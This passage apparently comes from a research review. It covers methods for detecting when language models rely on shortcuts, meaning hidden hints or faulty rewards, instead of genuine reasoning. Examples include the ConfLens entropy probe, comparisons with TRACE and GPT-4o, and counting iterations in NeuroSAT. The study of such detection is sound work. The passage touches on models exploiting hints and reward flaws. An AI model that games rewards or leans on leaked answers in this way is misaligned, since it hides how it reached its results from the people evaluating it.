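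This experiment shows that the answer was available early, but not that the model relied on it. The hint stayed in the prompt at every cut, so a model forced to answer immediately could repeat it, even if it would otherwise have worked out the answer.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, come closer to testing reliance. They counted a response as a shortcut only if the model was right with the hint and wrong without it. Their method, ConfLens, makes the model start its answer after each reasoning step and measures its uncertainty by the entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each possible first token. Entropy is low when one token has most of the probability.

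In one setting, the researchers trained a model on questions with hidden hints. ConfLens ranked a shortcut response above a genuine one with a probability of 0.87 in maths and 0.77 in code, compared with 0.92 and 0.71 for TRACE. ConfLens took about 0.35 seconds per maths question, while TRACE took 3.8. GPT-4o, which was given only the written reasoning, did much worse than either method in maths.

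*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) found that in ordinary reasoning, too, models often settle on an answer well before they stop writing. Stopping them at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with almost no loss of accuracy. A solver that commits early on an easy problem may therefore appear to be using a shortcut.

These experiments used hints and faulty rewards rather than leaks from planting, but a tester could do the same with planted problems by comparing when a model settles on an answer to an instance with the suspected leak and to an equally hard version without it. For a graph network such as NeuroSAT, the tester can count iterations instead of examining written reasoning. After two or three iterations, each literal has received information only from nearby clauses, so an answer that early would have to come from local patterns and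 counts. Geisler and colleagues report that NeuroSAT typically reaches its decision on satisfiable formulas after about 15 iterations, which fits a search better than a simple count.
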